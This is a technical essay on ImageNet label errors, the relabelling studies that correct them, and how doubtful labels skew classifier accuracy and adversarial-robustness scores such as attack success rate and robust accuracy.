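For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues collected real photographs that contain the companion but not the object. Several supervised classifiers labeled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present, including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, so a companion can have this effect without appearing in most of a class's images.

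They also found a case like the hypothetical closed lid on a notebook computer. Jets of water appear in both the "fireboat" and "fountain" classes but are more common in the "fireboat" class, and classifiers mistake many fountains with jets for fireboats. Associating jets with fireboats also makes the classifiers more accurate on images of fireboats.

A classifier can be marked correct on an image that no longer shows the labeled object. Standard preprocessing crops each image to a central square before classification, and Moayeri and colleagues found that this sometimes removes the object entirely. When Neuhaus and colleagues made one classifier rely less on things that often appear alongside the labeled object, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Several of the new errors were in classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where the object is often missing from the cropped image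 and the classifier had previously been marked correct without it.

Using context is not always a fault. Janouskova and colleagues object to calling every such association "spurious", because some objects are hard for both people and classifiers to recognise without their surroundings. Neuhaus and colleagues consider it a fault only when the accompanying feature alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class.

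### How auditors choose their classes

So much is wrong with the cat, sunglasses and weasel classes that they are poor guides to the rest of ImageNet. In the four weasel-family classes, the expert did not confirm the labels of 127 images, which is most of the images in those classes but only 0.25% of the validation set.

Kisel and colleagues also compiled a longer list of 151 problematic classes. They began with classes on which a strong classifier often disagreed with the labels, grouped them, and reviewed the groups by hand. OpenCLIP scored 73.5% on the validation images of these classes and 86.6% on the others. Part of this gap comes from how the classes were selected, since classes that are difficult for one classifier tend to be difficult for another. The search could also miss classes with consistent faults. If a class contained the same wrong animal in both the training and test images,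 a supervised classifier could learn the mistake and rarely disagree with the labels.

Luccioni and Rolnick avoided this bias by examining every wildlife class, so their 12.3% is a true error rate for wildlife. It cannot be extended to furniture or vehicles, which most people can identify without training. In their 2026 study, Kisel and colleagues relabelled 625 classes but left out most of the wildlife that only experts can identify, so they also ran an evaluation on the expert labels for the weasel family. An error rate for ImageNet as a whole requires labels for all 50,000 validation images, which Volkov and colleagues later produced.

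Estimates of how many classes have misleading accompanying features vary with the criterion. Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes and found 322 such features in 233 of them, counting only features that seemed able to produce the class prediction on their own. Singla and Feizi, using a looser criterion and a different network, had found 630 features in 357 classes. Neither search is complete. The looser one, for example, missed the feeder in hummingbird pictures.

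## What relabelling the whole test set found

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, with new labels for all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, 33.3% of the images have several acceptable labels, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. Their counts break down like this:

| Acceptable labels | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
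| One, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several, without the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The 12% is the sum of the second, fourth and fifth rows. Little more than half of the images belong in the first row, but standard scoring treats them all as if they did.

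### How the annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained a team of seven annotators. The team worked through the 1,000 classes in 97 groups of related classes, so that they would usually see easily confused classes together. After studying a group's pictures and settling its definitions, they drew a box around each object and gave the box one or more labels. The software suggested up to five boxes from an object detector and listed OpenCLIP's top 20 predicted classes, with example pictures. The organisers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.

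At first the annotators tried to label every visible object. In a picture of a hot-air balloon, this meant labelling a distant minivan and even its wheels, which people could identify only by zooming in and guessing from context. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing. Volkov and colleagues think the original rule is one reason their share of images with several labels is so high.

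Some of those images have more than one label for a single object. An agaric is a kind of mushroom, so the software adds "mushroom" whenever an annotator marks "agaric", and a woollen cardigan counts as both "cardigan" and "wool".

### Scoring with several acceptable labels

ReImageNet applies the rule given earlier for laptop and notebook, in which Lᵢ* is the set of annotators' labels for image i plus their equivalents. If pᵢ is the classifier's first answer and N is the set of images with no acceptable label, the accuracy on a set of images I is

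Accuracy (Acc) is the proportion of images in I but not in N for which pᵢ is in Lᵢ*.

In an imaginary beach photograph with the original label "lakeside", the annotators marked "shore" and "T-shirt". Volkov and colleagues treat "shore" and "lakeside" as equivalent, so Lᵢ* = {shore, T-shirt, lakeside}. The answer "lakeside" is right under both the old and the new labels, "T-shirt" is right only under the new ones, and "pier" is wrong under both. If the annotators had found no ImageNet object in the picture, it would not count.

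### Earlier relabellings and why they disagree

ReImageNet follows several other attempts, which put different questions to different people.

For ReaL, Beyer and colleagues collected candidate labels from six classifiers. Where all six agreed with the original label, as they did for 25,111 images, the researchers kept it without human review. This saved a lot of work but left in any mistake that the classifiers shared with the original label. For the remaining images, five crowd workers judged whether each candidate was present, answering yes or no only if they were 95% sure. A statistical model combined the votes, giving less weight to unreliable workers, and for animals it counted the original label as a sixth vote. The whole process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers dropped the other 3,163.

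Tsipras and colleagues followed their yes-or-no task with a second one. Workers saw all the plausible labels for a picture together, chose exactly one for each distinct object, and said which object was the main one. A portable computer could therefore be labelled a laptop or a notebook, but not both.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had three trained members of their team judge whether 182,597 different answers from 72 classifiers were acceptable. The answers covered about 40,000 images, half of them from the validation set. The reviewers found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images. After more training, the team reviewed 2,000 images again, this time considering human answers as well as the classifiers', and added labels to 531 of them.

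In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, a panel of five experts reviewed the 676 answers from one strong classifier that counted as mistakes under Shankar and colleagues' labels. In 298 cases, the panel found that the answer was correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong. The paper's title comes from one of the doubtful cases, in which the classifier answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough".

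In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) built a program that sorts a classifier's remaining errors by type and severity, using the existing multi-label annotations and no new annotators. They ran it on 962 models.

The label sets differ so much that the same classifier can score very differently on each. Volkov and colleagues tested two models on every set: GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, and EVA-02, a supervised classifier. The second column shows how often annotators found several labels for an image, and the third shows how often they rejected the original label.

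| Labels | Several labels | Original label rejected | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 18% | 2.3% | 78.2% | 96.3% |
| ReImageNet | 33% | 8.6% | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| ReaL | 15% | 9.7% | 77.5% | 91.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 22% | 15.3% | 73.9% | 84.7% |

The rejection rates exclude images with no acceptable label. Two of the sets cover only part of the validation images, but this hardly matters, because EVA-02 scores about 91% on each of those parts with ReImageNet's labels. Its score depends mainly on how many original labels the annotators kept. Shankar and colleagues' reviewers seldom rejected a label. Tsipras and colleagues' workers had to choose between similar breeds and species without expert knowledge, so some of their rejections are probably mistakes.

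### Which classifiers gain

Volkov and colleagues used both the original labels and their own to compare three kinds of classifier on the 48,114 images with at least one acceptable label. The multimodal models described each image in free text, and a program then picked the ImageNet class name whose embedding was closest to the description.

| Classifier | Kind | Original labels | New labels | Gain in points |
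|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| SigLIP2-g | zero-shot | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

The less a classifier depends on ImageNet's training labels, the more its score rises under the new labels. EVA-02 gains very little because two effects almost cancel out. The new scoring accepts extra answers on a third of the images, but EVA-02 loses credit wherever it gave an original label that the annotators rejected. A program that repeated the original label for every image would score about 91.4% on the new labels, the same as EVA-02.

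Kisel and colleagues had found the same pattern in March 2026 with new labels for 625 classes. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, gained 6.0 points and EVA-02 lost 0.1. They counted any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no acceptable label. This raises the scores of weak classifiers most, because they had seldom matched the original labels of those images. ReImageNet excludes such images, and the multimodal models still gain five to six points.

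### Learned habits or greater skill

One explanation for the difference is that supervised classifiers have learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, so they lose about as much accuracy as they gain when the labels are corrected. Another is that they are better at recognising these 1,000 classes, so they made fewer mistakes and have less to gain.

EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 16 percentage points on ReImageNet images where the only acceptable label is the original one. If it led only because it was more skilful, it should do at least as well as GPT-5.4 on images whose original label the annotators rejected. But on images with one acceptable label that differs from the original, EVA-02 scores 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scores 46.1%.

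The March study also shows what the classifiers answered instead. Kisel and colleagues report how many answers were right under the old labels, under the new ones and under both. From these figures one can work out how often each classifier gave the rejected label on the 2,972 images where the annotators had replaced it:

| Classifier | Gave the rejected original label | Gave an acceptable label |
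|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 55% | 28% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% |

EVA-02 gave the rejected label more than twice as often as an acceptable one. Habits learned from ImageNet's labels can't explain all of this. Some original labels are wrong because the object looks like something else, and a classifier can make the same mistake without having learned it from ImageNet. SigLIP 2 was not trained on ImageNet's labels and still gave the rejected label about half the time. The evidence for learned habits is that the supervised classifiers gave it more often than SigLIP 2 did.

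Kisel and colleagues used DINOv3, a family of networks trained on images without labels, in two ways that allow a closer comparison. One version took its answer from the labels of the 11 most similar ImageNet training images, and the other matched the picture to class names. The new labels raised accuracy by 1.4 points for the version using training labels and by 4.1 points for the version using names. The version using training labels gave the rejected label 54% of the time, compared with 44% for the other. It also used a much larger network, but it is not obvious that a larger network would make more of ImageNet's own mistakes.

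Beyer and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the training set instead of 90. Accuracy on the original ImageNet labels barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.9%, but ReaL accuracy, which measures agreement with people's judgements, fell from 82.5% to 81.6%.

Naming the most prominent object does not fully explain how classifiers match the original label on images with several objects. Tsipras and colleagues examined 650 images for which most annotators chose a main object other than the labelled one. The classifiers still gave the original label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, they answered "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, for pictures in which people considered the military uniform the main object. The helmet is distinctive, so the result could partly reflect a tendency to name unusual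 objects.

#### Whether the new labels can be trusted here

These results depend on the annotators having been right to reject the original label, and Kisel and colleagues found that they often weren't. In a second round, annotators re-examined the images with rejected labels and saw the old label, the new one and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, without knowing which was which. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with a single new label, they judged the new label completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. Some of EVA-02's "rejected" answers may therefore have been correct.

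The ReImageNet annotators also saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, and in the current round of checking the annotators see the answers of multimodal models. These suggestions could bias the labels towards the answers of zero-shot and multimodal classifiers and exaggerate their gains.

The weasel-family images are a useful check on both problems because an expert labelled them. Kisel and colleagues tested classifiers on 159 of these images. On the 112 whose original label the expert kept, EVA-02 scored 90.2%, GPT-4o 88.4% and the largest SigLIP 2 model 92.9%, so they were about equally good at recognising the animals. On the 47 whose label the expert replaced, EVA-02 fell to 57.4% and GPT-4o to 74.5%, but SigLIP 2 fell only to 89.4%.

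These results favour the habit explanation, but the second group has only 47 images. Kisel and colleagues had also renamed the "black-footed ferret" class "domestic ferret", a correction that models can use only if they read class names, which supervised classifiers don't. EVA-02 recognised 60% of the animals that the expert called domestic ferrets, compared with 74% of those that ImageNet had labelled "black-footed ferret". That is consistent with EVA-02 having learned to label some pet ferrets as polecats, as ImageNet's labels do.

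#### What habit does not explain

Habit explains why supervised classifiers gain so little, but it doesn't explain all of their lead. EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9% on images where the old and new labels agree on a single answer, and wrong labels can't explain that gap.

Some of that gap comes from how the multimodal models answered. GPT-4o scored 70.9% on the original labels when it described pictures freely, but 76.4% when it had the full list of classes and a program matched any answer outside the list to the nearest class name. Even with the better method, it trailed EVA-02 by 10 points on the March study's images with one agreed label. EVA-02 is probably better at recognising many of these classes, and it has also learned from its training images how ImageNet uses each name. Correcting labels one image at a time cannot separate these two advantages.

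### The ImageNet-V2 dispute

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by following the original collection process as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original validation set. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Another possible explanation was that researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old test images over the years. However, classifiers that did better on the old set had an even larger lead on the new one, which is evidence against that explanation.

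In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues argue that much of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 comes from scoring. By their count, 48% of the ImageNet-V2 images have several correct labels, compared with 16% of the original validation images. Standard scoring accepts only one label per image, so a classifier that names a different correct object would lose more points on the new set. They tested 315 classifiers and found drops of about 6 to 14 points with standard scoring. When they accepted any correct label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point.

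The weakness of this comparison is that Anzaku and colleagues used ReaL's labels for the old images and their own for the new ones. ReaL's workers approved a label only when they were 95% sure, and ReImageNet later found several labels on twice as many of the same images as ReaL had. If the annotators of the new images accepted labels more readily, classifiers would have had an easier test on ImageNet-V2, and the drop would have shrunk even if the old and new images were equally crowded.

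Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem because the same reviewers judged both sets. In their sample of 1,000 images from each, 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones had several correct labels, a much smaller difference. Accepting any correct label still left every classifier with a drop of 5 to 8 points. The five human labellers also took the test, and each scored within one point on the two sets:

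| Who answered | Original images | ImageNet-V2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| Best classifier (FixRes) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Best human labeller | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

Three of the five labellers, not including the best one, had reviewed these images a year earlier. The labellers also helped decide which answers were acceptable. This may have raised their scores, but it should have raised them on both sets alike.

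A third explanation is that Recht and colleagues selected harder images than they intended. They matched the new images to the old ones by the share of workers who had approved each label, and Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that errors in estimating this share had made the new set harder. According to Anzaku and colleagues, this explanation leaves only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. The explanations overlap, because an image with several objects may also receive fewer approvals for any one of them, so their effects can't be added together. The result from Shankar and colleagues is the better guide to how much the extra labels matter, because they used the same procedure for both sets. It suggests that images with several correct labels account for a large part of the drop, perhaps half.

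### The case for keeping the original labels

More than a decade of published results uses the 2012 labels, and rescoring an old classifier on new labels requires its predictions. The relabellings also disagree. EVA-02 scores from 84.7% to 96.3% depending on which one is used, so a researcher who gave up the original labels would have to decide which replacement to trust.

Changing the labels also makes little difference to many comparisons between classifiers. Across Shankar and colleagues' 72 classifiers, accepting several labels per image raised accuracy by a median of 8.9 points, but the old and new scores lay almost on a straight line and few classifiers changed rank. Peychev and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy predicts what kinds of errors a classifier makes, and that the share of severe errors falls quickly as accuracy rises. They also found that missing labels explain up to 60%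 of the apparent errors. A classifier with a higher score on the original labels is therefore usually better by stricter standards too, even though the score is too low.

Among stronger classifiers, gains in accuracy on the original labels came with smaller gains in ReaL accuracy. Beyer and colleagues divided their models into a less accurate and a more accurate half. Each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the less accurate half, but only 0.51 in the more accurate half. The original labels agreed with ReaL on 90.0% of images, and two classifiers scored higher than that.

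Rankings also change more when the comparison includes different kinds of classifier. In the ReImageNet results for ten models, EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 stay first and second, and the three multimodal models stay at the bottom. The five in between all change places. EfficientNetV2 drops from third to fifth as two zero-shot SigLIP 2 models overtake it. The March study found the same moves among the corresponding models. On the images where that study replaced the original label with a single new one, the order nearly reversed. Four multimodal models took the top four places, and EVA-02 came twelfth out of 13.

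Shankar and colleagues tested classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, most of them trained on ImageNet's own labels. Such classifiers would share many of the same biases, so correcting the labels would change their scores by similar amounts and leave their ranking unchanged. The original labels are reasonably safe for comparing two supervised classifiers that are several points apart, but they are a poor basis for comparing a supervised classifier with a zero-shot or multimodal one, or for choosing between top classifiers separated by a fraction of a point. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* that at least 6% of the validation labels are wrong, and they also warn against relying on test accuracy when choosing a model.

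New labels also become outdated. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 supposed mistakes, of which 221 were answers that no classifier in the earlier review had given, so nobody had judged them. The panel initially accepted 140 of these as correct. A set of acceptable labels built from older classifiers' answers will therefore tend to count a better classifier's correct answers as wrong until someone checks them.

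### Limits of the new labels

ReImageNet depends less on classifiers' suggestions, since its annotators could label any object they noticed, but it has other weaknesses. Volkov and colleagues warn that the annotators, who came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, may have missed nuances in classes such as "abaya", a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. None was an expert on the many animal species, and they relied on online sources for these. They all used one table of definitions, which kept their labels consistent, but a wrong definition would affect every image they applied it to.

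Accepting any correct label is also lenient. A classifier gets full credit for "T-shirt" in a portrait of someone holding a trombone. Even so, accuracy hardly rises with the number of labels. GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% on images with one label and 79.0% on images with six or more, and EVA-02 scores 91.5% and 92.3%. Volkov and colleagues suggest that crowded scenes are harder to recognise, which offsets the extra chances to be right.

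They also tried a stricter test on 38,628 crops, each as large as possible while containing only one labelled object. EVA-02 scored 77.8% and the zero-shot SigLIP2-g scored 78.9%, which reversed their order. Cropping may have hurt supervised classifiers more because they learn from whole photographs.

Finally, ReImageNet corrects only the validation set. Supervised classifiers still learn from the old training labels, and the revised definitions describe the validation images, which in some classes differ from the training images. A supervised classifier can therefore lose points for using a class name the way it is used in the training data. Beyer and colleagues showed that cleaner training labels can help. They removed training images whose labels didn't match a strong classifier's predictions, which left about 90% of the set. After 900 passes through the remaining images, ResNet-50's ReaL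 accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.6% when it trained on the full set. The strong classifier was itself trained on ImageNet's labels, so it could not be expected to catch mistakes it had learned from them.

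## What an attack's score measures when the label is doubtful

The relabelling studies scored answers on unaltered photographs. An evaluation under attack uses the original label to choose the images on which the classifier counts as correct, and again to decide whether the attack has made it wrong, so a doubtful label can distort both steps.

### The two scores in symbols

For each image i in a test set I, let yᵢ be the original label, pᵢ the classifier's first answer before the attack and qᵢ its first answer afterwards. With # for "the number of", the usual scores for an untargeted attack are

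attack success rate = #{i : pᵢ = yᵢ and qᵢ ≠ yᵢ} ÷ #{i : pᵢ = yᵢ}

robust accuracy = #{i : pᵢ = yᵢ and qᵢ = yᵢ} ÷ #I

Attack success rate is a share of the initially correct images, while robust accuracy is a share of all images. Robust accuracy therefore equals top-1 accuracy multiplied by (1 − attack success rate).

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used public leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Checking every change is not feasible, so evaluators run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

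To allow for several right answers, replace the label with Lᵢ*, the set of acceptable labels including equivalents:

attack success rate* = #{i : pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ* and qᵢ ∉ Lᵢ*} ÷ #{i : pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ*}

robust accuracy* = #{i : pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ* and qᵢ ∈ Lᵢ*} ÷ #I

Images with no acceptable label drop out of I. A targeted attack aimed at an unrelated class has less need of this correction.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier returns the original label on 850 of 1,000 images, and 30 of those 850 labels are wrong. Suppose also that an attack changes 600 of the 850 answers.

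| Original label | Effect of the attack | Images | Standard score | With acceptable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | answer moves to a class not in the picture | 485 | success | success |
| right | answer moves to another class that fits | 100 | success | still right |
| right | answer does not move | 235 | robust | robust |
| wrong | answer moves to the true class | 15 | success | mistake corrected |
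| wrong | answer does not move | 15 | robust | wrong throughout |

The reported attack success rate is 600 ÷ 850, or 70.6%. Counting only right answers that the attack made wrong gives 485 ÷ 820, or 59.1%. The second denominator excludes the 30 mislabelled images because the classifier was already wrong on them. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) supports this exclusion because it treats a prior disagreement with the reference answer as an ordinary error, not an adversarial one.

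Robust accuracy also changes. The standard figure is 25.0%, from the 250 answers that the attack did not change, but 15 of those were wrong from the start. Scoring against acceptable labels removes those 15 and adds the 100 answers that changed to another class that fits the image, which raises the figure to 33.5%.

Both corrected figures leave out the 150 images on which the classifier did not return the original label. Some of its answers there may have been acceptable, but the attacker had no reason to change them because they already counted as failures under the standard score. If 60 of them were acceptable, the classifier would have 880 right answers before the attack. The success rate could then be between 485 ÷ 880 (55.1%) and 545 ÷ 880 (61.9%), and finding the exact rate would require attacking those 60 images.

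### Which way the error runs

In this example the standard score makes the attack look more damaging than it was, but the opposite can happen too. Suppose that n images count as initially correct and w of them have wrong labels. Let a be the number of right answers that the attack makes wrong, b the number that it moves to another acceptable class, and c the number of wrongly labelled images whose answer moves at all. The standard rate is (a + b + c) ÷ n, and the corrected rate is r = a ÷ (n − w). Rearranging the two expressions shows that the standard rate is too high exactly when

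b + c > r × w.

In the example, b + c is 115 and r × w is about 18. If the attack had changed only 5 answers to another fitting class and only 5 answers on wrongly labelled images, the standard rate would have been 495 ÷ 850, or 58.2%, slightly below the corrected 59.1%.

On ImageNet, b is probably large enough to settle the question for untargeted attacks. A third of the validation images have several acceptable labels, and *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that about 71% of the transferred adversarial examples were classified into one of the model's top five classes. That figure is not an estimate of b, because a class can rank in the top five without being an acceptable label.

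### Starting from the "correct" images

The software that Croce and colleagues publish with their leaderboard includes a demonstration of the usual procedure on 50 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The classifier gets 46 right, and the program attacks only those. The first attack changes 19 answers and the second changes one more, which leaves 26 of the 50 classified correctly, a robust accuracy of 52%.

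Attack evaluations start from images that the classifier gets right, since there is little point in attacking an answer that is already wrong. On ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if it matches the original label, so this selection favours images on which the classifier reproduces the dataset's labelling patterns. In Kisel and colleagues' March 2026 study, annotators replaced the labels of 2,972 images. On these images, an attack evaluation would start from about 1,800 "correct" answers for EVA-02 and about 900 for Qwen3-VL, all of them labels that the annotators had rejected. For each classifier, it would leave out the images on which that classifier gave an acceptable answer.

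Attack success rates for two classifiers can therefore come from different sets of images, with more doubtful labels in the set for the classifier that has learned more of ImageNet's associations. The effect on the success rate is hard to predict. A "dog sled" prediction that depends on the snow may be easier to change than one that depends on the sled, but it could also be harder to change if the classifier associates snow with dog sleds strongly enough.

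Robust accuracy divides by all the images, so its denominator does not shift. But it counts an acceptable answer other than the original label as a failure, even before any attack begins.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* describes a contest in which every team attacked the same 15,000 validation images, 15 per class. An image was included only if the target models predicted its label. This makes the attacks comparable, but a mislabelled image can still pass, because several networks trained on the same labels can all predict the same wrong one. The rule also removes images for which a target model gave a correct answer that differed from the label.

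### Why the attack has to run again

A researcher who has kept old adversarial images could rescore them, counting any acceptable label as correct. In the worked example, this gives the 59.1%. That figure overstates the classifier's robustness, because the attacker was only trying to change the prediction from "notebook" and could stop once it became "laptop". An attacker who knew that "laptop" also counted as correct would have kept altering the image to get a different class.

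AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, runs four attacks in turn and, as Croce and colleagues explain, applies each one only to the images on which the earlier ones failed. If the first attack changes the classifier's prediction from "notebook" to "laptop", the other three never run on that image.

The label also steers an attack while it is running. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, adjust the pixels so as to raise the quantity

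M = (highest probability of any class other than y) − (probability of y).

Suppose that a classifier gives a clean picture probabilities of 60% for "notebook", 30% for "laptop" and 5% for "desk", and that the original label is "notebook". The closest rival is "laptop", so the attack is likely to raise that. When "laptop" reaches 45%, "notebook" has fallen to 30% and "desk" stands at 10%, M is 15 percentage points and the attack has succeeded. If both computer names are acceptable, the matching quantity would be

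M* = (highest probability of any class outside L*) − (highest probability of any class in L*).

For the same altered picture, M* is 10 − 45, or −35 points. The attack is still far from success, and raising "desk" from the start would have worked better.

*Guessing Smart* (2018) describes an attack meant to make an image service label a person as a bear. While the attack ran, the attackers accepted any top answer containing the word "bear", such as "grizzly bear" or "brown bear", so that the search would not get stuck on one of these labels. They also required that words such as "face" and "person" appear nowhere in the service's answers. An untargeted attack could do the reverse and reject every acceptable label for the original picture.

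We can set bounds on a new attack's success rate in the worked example. If an image's original label is acceptable, any alteration that moves the classifier's answer outside the acceptable set also moves it away from the original label. The 235 correctly labelled images whose answers did not change would therefore survive again, provided the first attack changed the answer wherever this was possible. The new attack could add at most the 100 images that had moved to another fitting class. Its success rate would be between 485 ÷ 820 (59.1%) and 585 ÷ 820 (71.3%), and the upper end is higher than the 70.6% originally reported.

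An attack can also overstate a classifier's robustness if it is poorly suited to that classifier. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 classifier that has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the classifier's design.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

So far we have assumed that the same labels are acceptable before and after an attack. That is reasonable when nobody can see the changes to the image, but an unrestricted attack may change which labels are correct.

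Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful attack, according to what the classifier's answer on the altered picture has to differ from:

- **Prediction change:** the classifier's own answer on the original picture.
- **Corrupted instance:** the true label of the original picture.
- **Error region:** the true label of the altered picture.

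The three definitions agree if the classifier was right at first and the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. Otherwise they can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees the classifier gets the altered input wrong. A perfect classifier never fails by that definition, but it can look fragile by the other two because it changes its answer whenever the true label changes.

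Their mathematical example shows the opposite problem, a classifier that looks robust because its answer rarely changes. The inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the true answer is "yes" when 10 particular bits are all 1, and a classifier has learned to require those 10 and 90 others. An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's answer. By their bound, however, at most 11 flips on average are enough to make it wrong, because the attacker only has to turn the true answer into "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

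The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that altered inputs usually have no labels of their own, so it uses the true label of the original input instead. With ImageNet, evaluators also assume that the original image's dataset label is correct.

### Closing a laptop's lid

*SemanticAdv* (2019) introduced an attack that uses an image generator to edit one meaningful attribute of a picture. A similar attack could start from a photograph of an open computer labelled "laptop" and close its lid. If the classifier's answer then changes from "laptop" to "notebook", the standard score counts the attack as a success, but whether "notebook" is an error depends on what defines the class.

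| Standard | Right answer, lid open | Right answer, lid closed | Is "notebook" an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label carried over | laptop | laptop | yes |
| WordNet definitions | laptop or notebook | laptop or notebook | no |
| Dataset's habit, if closed machines are mostly "notebook" | laptop | notebook | no |
| Older usage, for a large and powerful machine | laptop | laptop | yes |

The answer "laptop" is still correct after the lid is closed if we go by the class names, because the definitions that Kisel and colleagues quote do not mention the lid. But in the hypothetical figures used earlier, 86% of closed machines had the label "notebook", so a classifier that kept answering "laptop" would usually be wrong by the dataset's labels, even though it would count as robust under the attack score.

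Of the standards in the table, only the older usage, in which a laptop was the larger and more powerful machine, makes "notebook" a mistake about the computer itself. But that usage doesn't depend on whether the lid is open, and an evaluator who adopted it would have to relabel the open computers first. For most purposes, "notebook" is not an error under either the class name or the dataset's usual labeling, and the attack is recorded as a success because the evaluation carried over a label that excluded an equally good answer.

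Asking people to check the altered pictures does not remove this problem unless they see the classifier's new answer and judge whether it fits. In the competition, five people compared each altered picture with its original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. They would presumably vote that a closed laptop is still the same thing. The attack would then count as a success if the classifier answered "notebook", because that differs from the original label. An attack on a wrongly labelled image would also pass this check if it led the classifier to the true class.

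Elsayed and colleagues observe that an image altered by a computer probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, so its real class is hard to determine. For example, a closed laptop seen from above can look like a ring binder. Judges who have seen the original picture know that it shows a laptop, but someone who sees only the altered version might answer "binder".

If a classifier names many machines differently when they are open than when they are closed, it is using the lid to choose between two classes whose definitions do not mention a lid. Researchers can report this as evidence about what the classifier has learned without calling either answer wrong.

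### Kamberov's argument about ambiguous classes

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, argues that some classification problems have no robust classifier at all, because their classes are ambiguous. The argument depends on four definitions:

- **Doppelgängers** are two different inputs that a person, at a given time, cannot tell apart with the knowledge available.
- **Adversarial Doppelgängers** are Doppelgängers to which the classifier gives different labels.
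- **A regular classifier** has no adversarial Doppelgängers.
- **A well-defined problem** with m labels is one for which some regular classifier uses all m labels.

People may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still be able to tell A from C. Suppose that people cannot feel a difference of less than 2% between two weights. A weight of 100 grams then feels the same as one of 101 grams, and 36 steps, each too small to feel, lead from 100 grams to 200. If a classifier calls the 100-gram weight "light" and the 200-gram weight "heavy", its label must change at one of these steps, where two weights that feel the same get different labels.

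Kamberov proves more generally that if chains of this kind connect all the inputs, every classifier that uses two or more labels has adversarial Doppelgängers. If the inputs fall into K groups with no chain between them, a regular classifier with m labels exists exactly when m is at most K. If m is greater than K, no training method can remove all adversarial Doppelgängers.

#### What the argument leaves out

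The proof is valid, but it shows only that two of the classifier's answers differ, not that either is an unacceptable label. Kamberov gives the example of two pictures of a cat that most people cannot tell apart. One network labels one picture "Persian" and the other "tabby". Persian is a breed and tabby is a coat pattern, so a cat can be both, and the network may not have made a mistake even though its answers are inconsistent.

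The inconsistency can be harmless when names overlap. Suppose "light" is acceptable for anything up to 150 grams and "heavy" for anything from 140 grams upwards. A classifier that switches from "light" to "heavy" at 145 grams still has adversarial Doppelgängers, but they all lie between about 142 and 148 grams, where both names are acceptable. The classifier can therefore always be right, even though the theorem shows that it can't be perfectly consistent. If the definition instead changes sharply at 145 grams, a classifier that follows it perfectly will also have adversarial Doppelgängers.

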